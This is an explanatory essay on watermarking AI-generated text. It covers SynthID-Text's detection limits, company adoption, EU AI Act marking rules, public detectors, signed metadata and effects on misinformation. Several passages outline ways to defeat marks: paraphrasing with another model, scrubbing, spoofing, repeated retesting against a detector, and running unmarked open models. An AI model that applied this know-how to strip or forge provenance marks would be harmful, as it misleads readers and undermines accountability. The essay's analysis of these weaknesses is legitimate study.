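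Someone who searches for the highest-scoring passages will overestimate how much of them is marked. He, Zhao and colleagues correct for this with a method that gives a minimum for the share of tokens that still carry the mark. The minimum remains valid when readers choose passages after looking at the scores.

They tested the method on a 5,454-token report that combined excerpts from a real account of a database failure with analysis that a language model wrote and they lightly edited. The model's sections made up 2,095 of the tokens. The method detected the watermark and estimated the minimum share of watermarked text in chosen passages. The experiment used Gumbel sampling, though the framework also covers Tournament sampling.

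The minimum share of a text that a model wrote is much more useful to a reader than a yes-or-no answer. It still cannot show that a person wrote the rest, because editing can erase the watermark from words the model chose.

### Editing, removal and forgery

Dathathri and colleagues concede that edits weaken the watermark. Changing a word also changes the seeds at the next few positions, so it can affect the evidence at those positions as well as its own. A watermark often survives light editing. He, Shang and colleagues deleted 10% or 20% of the words at random, or replaced them with synonyms, and their tests kept high detection power.

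Paraphrasing by another language model is a more serious problem. The *Nature* paper notes in its defence that this usually changes the text significantly. Anthropic similarly writes that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is a fair answer when a person does the rewriting, but not when another AI does, because the text is still AI-generated. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considered this kind of vulnerability the main obstacle to wide adoption.

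The team also lists deliberate attacks as a limitation, namely "stealing" (learning enough about the pattern to exploit it), "scrubbing" (removing the mark) and "spoofing" (forging it). Spoofing is the most worrying for an accused person, since it could put a mark on text that the model never wrote. A stricter threshold does not protect against this, because it only guards against text matching the pattern by chance.

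Omidi and colleagues' *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, proves that the simple average score has a weakness an attacker can use to defeat detection.

According to the title of a *Nature* editorial on the DeepMind work, AI watermarking "must be watertight to be effective". Dathathri and colleagues ask for less, writing that generative watermarks are not a complete solution and are "complementary" to other approaches.

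The right standard depends on how the result will be used. The editorial's standard is right if a watermark alone will be used to justify a punishment, or if its absence will be used to certify that a human wrote the text, and SynthID-Text does not meet it. That standard is too strict for a fact-checker looking for leads, or for a company trying to keep its own model's output out of its training data. A detector that finds most unedited watermarked text is still useful to them.

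## Why adoption matters, and what marking does about misinformation

Even a perfect detector for Gemini's text would tell a fact-checker nothing about an article that came from another company's chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, writing that generative watermarks "require coordination between actors running the LLM text generation services". Their argument runs as follows:

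1. A detector recognises only text whose generator applied a watermark, and it needs the key that the generator used.
2. Other companies may not apply a watermark.
3. People can run openly released models on their own machines, where it is difficult to make them apply one.
4. So a watermark from one company identifies only part of all AI text, and finding the rest takes other methods, such as post hoc detection.

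While few companies watermark their AI text, adoption matters much more than detector accuracy. The share of all AI text that a detector finds is the share that is watermarked multiplied by the detection rate. If only one company watermarks its text, and it produces a fifth of all AI text, a detector with the 85% detection rate from the *Nature* experiments would find 17% of the total. A perfect detector would raise this to only 20%, whereas persuading a second company of the same size to join would raise it to 34%.

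Open models are the hardest part of the problem. SynthID-Text does not change the trained model, so whoever downloads an open model decides whether to turn the watermark on.

### Free code and the cost of going first

The team released its code in October 2024, hoping to "facilitate further development of watermarking and responsible use of LLM systems". Any developer could then add a tested watermark without designing one.

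The release made watermarking cheap but gave companies little reason to do it. If only one company marks its text, it risks losing customers who dislike the mark to competitors. According to SmarterX, OpenAI built a text watermark in 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and chose not to release it.

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 drew the sort of reaction a company might fear. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026), John Gruber wrote that the plan "ought to be poison to the Claude brand". One angry blog post doesn't show how many customers a company would lose, but reactions like this give each company a reason to wait for the others. A law that binds all of them at once can remove that reason, which free code cannot do.

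### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible".

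The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The European Audiovisual Observatory says that under the revised text, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, which has now passed. The law firm Cobalt adds that companies need not mark content that was already in circulation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

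A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. These totals are a poor guide to how much text carries a mark, since 163 of the 266 signed only the section on visible labels, which is for organisations that use AI systems. The signatories to the section for providers matter more, and they include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The November list does not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies outside the Code must still follow the law if they serve the European market, but they have to convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

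This is close to the coordination the *Nature* team said was necessary, although the paper does not call for a law. The law deals well with the second premise, that other companies may not take part. It does much less about the third, because a regulator can fine a company that runs a chatbot but can hardly inspect every computer with an open model installed.

### Which companies mark their text

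Anthropic announced on 14 August that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text. Adoption by a direct competitor is a success for DeepMind's decision to publish the method. But Anthropic gives the EU law as its reason. The law created the demand for marking, and SynthID-Text was one published method already available to meet it.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, including for customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. It has also been adding the watermark to older models, including Claude Opus 3. The United Nations University points out that European law does not require marking for users elsewhere, and calls the worldwide policy a choice. Anthropic says it applies the watermark everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region, and that it is still evaluating other approaches. The worldwide coverage may therefore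 not be permanent.

Google has marked text in the Gemini app since 2024, but it has been less clear about whether it marks text from the API, the interface through which other companies build Gemini into their products. The best evidence is a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer of a small European game asked because the law required the game's generated text to carry a mark. Someone replying on Google's behalf first said that API text had no watermark and that none was planned. After checking with the team, the same person corrected this and wrote that the text does carry SynthID, as does text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's developer tools.

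The correction is probably right, since it followed an internal check. But a later reply didn't give the date marking began on each model, and it included a warning that forum replies are not legal advice, so a developer has little to put in a compliance file.

OpenAI committed to marking by signing the Code, but it is unclear whether all of ChatGPT's text carried a watermark when the transition ended on 2 December. Axios reported in August that the company's watermarking focused on images and audio, while the Center for European Policy Analysis says it is testing text watermarks for ChatGPT.

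### Many watermarks and no common test

When several companies adopt watermarking, each has its own key, so a teacher who wants to know whether any major chatbot wrote an essay would need a separate answer from each company.

Combining those answers also makes false positives more likely. Suppose ten companies each run a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given human-written essay is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. To bring the combined rate back to about 1%, each detector needs a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the 100-token texts in the weather example, that lowers the detection rate from about 80% to about 50%. The drop is smaller for longer texts, but every extra key reduces detection somewhat.

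Most people cannot run the tests. Google said in its forum reply that there is no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. Its open-source detector works only for developers who run a model themselves and hold the keys. A detection service for Google Cloud customers is in private preview for images, and text support is still in development. Anthropic's text detector is also closed to the general public. Stellman (2026) writes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that the labs keep detectors and their keys tightly controlled.

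This caution is justified because the same secret key both creates and detects a SynthID-Text watermark, so publishing it would let anyone forge the mark. Even a public detection website that kept the key hidden would help people remove watermarks, because they could reword a text and retest it until the site no longer detected the watermark. Limiting queries would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

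Google has accepted that risk for other media. On 7 October 2026, it announced a public platform for checking online content, the SynthID Detector, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). A limited group of testers had used the detector since 2025. It recognises SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Support for Apple is coming soon, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

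The detector accepts images, video and audio, but not text. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists 20 file formats and notes that Google limits daily use and bans bulk checking by software. The site warns that the detector "is not a general AI detector".

The portal shows that competitors can share one public test. A similar service for text could pass each query to several companies' detectors without revealing their keys. Legal pressure for such a service may grow. According to developers in the forum thread, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) let a company rely on the marking built into a model it uses, but require that detection be available too.

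### Signed metadata

Files can also carry a signed record of their origin. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and camera makers and photo-editing programs use it. For example, when Claude creates an image file, Anthropic's software attaches a note saying that Claude made or processed it.

The company digitally signs the note with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. The company can therefore let everyone check signatures. Anthropic offers everyone a free checker for its file credentials but restricts its text detector.

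Metadata is stored alongside the content, so a screenshot, a format conversion or resaving the file can strip it. SynthID's image watermarks are in the pixels, so they can survive a screenshot. A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting, which leaves file metadata behind. The methods therefore make up for each other's weaknesses to some extent. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the Act's standards, and so expects companies to combine several.

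### Origin and truth

Citing earlier work, Dathathri and colleagues write in the abstract of the *Nature* paper that watermarking can "help identify synthetic text and limit accidental or deliberate misuse". This is a reasonable hope, but the paper does not establish it. Their experiments measure quality, detection, variety and speed, and none tests whether a watermark changes what people believe or share.

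A watermark is evidence of where a text came from, not of whether it is true. If a health ministry uses Claude to translate accurate vaccine advice, the translations will carry the mark, while a rumour about the same vaccine that someone invents and types by hand will not. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the same point and adds that much false information does not come from AI and that people often share whatever confirms their biases. It also fears that marking rules will unfairly stigmatise legitimate AI content.

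European law partly recognises the difference. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The exception makes sense because a named editor who answers for errors protects readers better than an AI label does.

How much a watermark limits misuse depends on who is misusing the text and how much effort they will make. Someone might ask a chatbot about a medicine, get a wrong answer and paste it into an online forum in good faith. The pasted text would still carry the watermark, and a notice that a chatbot wrote the post could prompt readers to check it. But forum posts are short, and in the weather example, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would catch fewer than half of marked posts of 50 tokens.

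Someone also has to check text for the marks. The law firm Covington, writing about the Commission's draft guidelines, says platforms that only pass on other people's content do not count as deployers under the Act. The guidelines encourage these platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not require a forum to look for them. A forum that did look, using a test with a 1% false-positive rate, would wrongly flag 100,000 of every ten million human-written posts.

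Watermarks should work much better against bulk output from popular chatbots, because evidence adds up across texts. Suppose one account publishes 50 posts of 50 tokens each, all from the same watermarked model. Each post is hard to judge alone, but together they contain 2,500 tokens. If the word choices are as open as in the weather example, a typical score for the whole set is 15.5 standard errors above chance. A platform with access to the detector could identify the account with great confidence. Google could also check the web pages it indexes for its own watermark, without help from other companies.

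People who mass-produce low-quality content often want to put in as little effort as possible, so many will stay with a familiar chatbot and its default settings. *Why AI text watermarks — like Claude’s — are a great tool against slop*, by a writer and editor, notes that users cannot turn Claude's watermark off. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* likewise suggests that marks may deter low-effort content, but warns that they do not show how a person used AI. Nature's *Can Anthropic’s invisible watermarks curb ‘AI slop’?* (2026) reports that researchers remain sceptical that marks deter even such content.

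A determined deceiver, such as a propaganda team, can however run an open model without a watermark or use one to rewrite marked text, and neither takes much money or skill. Writing false stories also doesn't require the best model available. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that watermarking is unlikely to work because most schemes so far have proved easy to remove. *AI firms are watermarking generated text*, a New Scientist article from August 2026, likewise says in its headline that watermarking "won't work".

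The critics are right about this kind of adversary, and Dathathri conceded in a Hugging Face post that SynthID-Text was not built to stop one directly. But "won't work" is too strong as a general verdict. Plenty of deliberate misuse is lazy, and a watermark that catches only that still reduces the amount of misleading text that others have to examine by hand. The *Nature* team's word "limit" is fair for lazy misuse, but it would be misleading as a promise about organised disinformation.

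### Trusting text that has no mark

If platforms label watermarked posts, readers may come to trust the posts without a label. Suppose that AI wrote 500 of 1,000 posts, that 300 of those came from watermarked models, and that the detector catches 85% of the 300. Leaving false positives aside, 255 posts get a label. AI wrote 245 of the 745 posts without one. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that AI wrote a post from a half to about a third, which is far from ruling it out.

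A missing label could be an even worse guide to honesty. Suppose 20 of the 500 AI posts are deliberate lies whose authors all chose models without a watermark. Lies would make up 4% of all the AI posts, about 8% of those without a label, and none of those with one. Readers who trusted posts more because they had no label would be trusting the group that contained all the lies.

The companies warn against this mistake. Google states on its portal that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI, and Anthropic says much the same about text on its support page. But few people who read a social media post will see those pages. For now the danger is smaller for text than for images, because ordinary readers cannot test text and so cannot discover that a mark is missing. The danger would grow if platforms gained access to the detectors and labelled only the posts that tested positive. A platform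 that does this should tell readers, beside the posts, that an unlabelled post may also come from AI.
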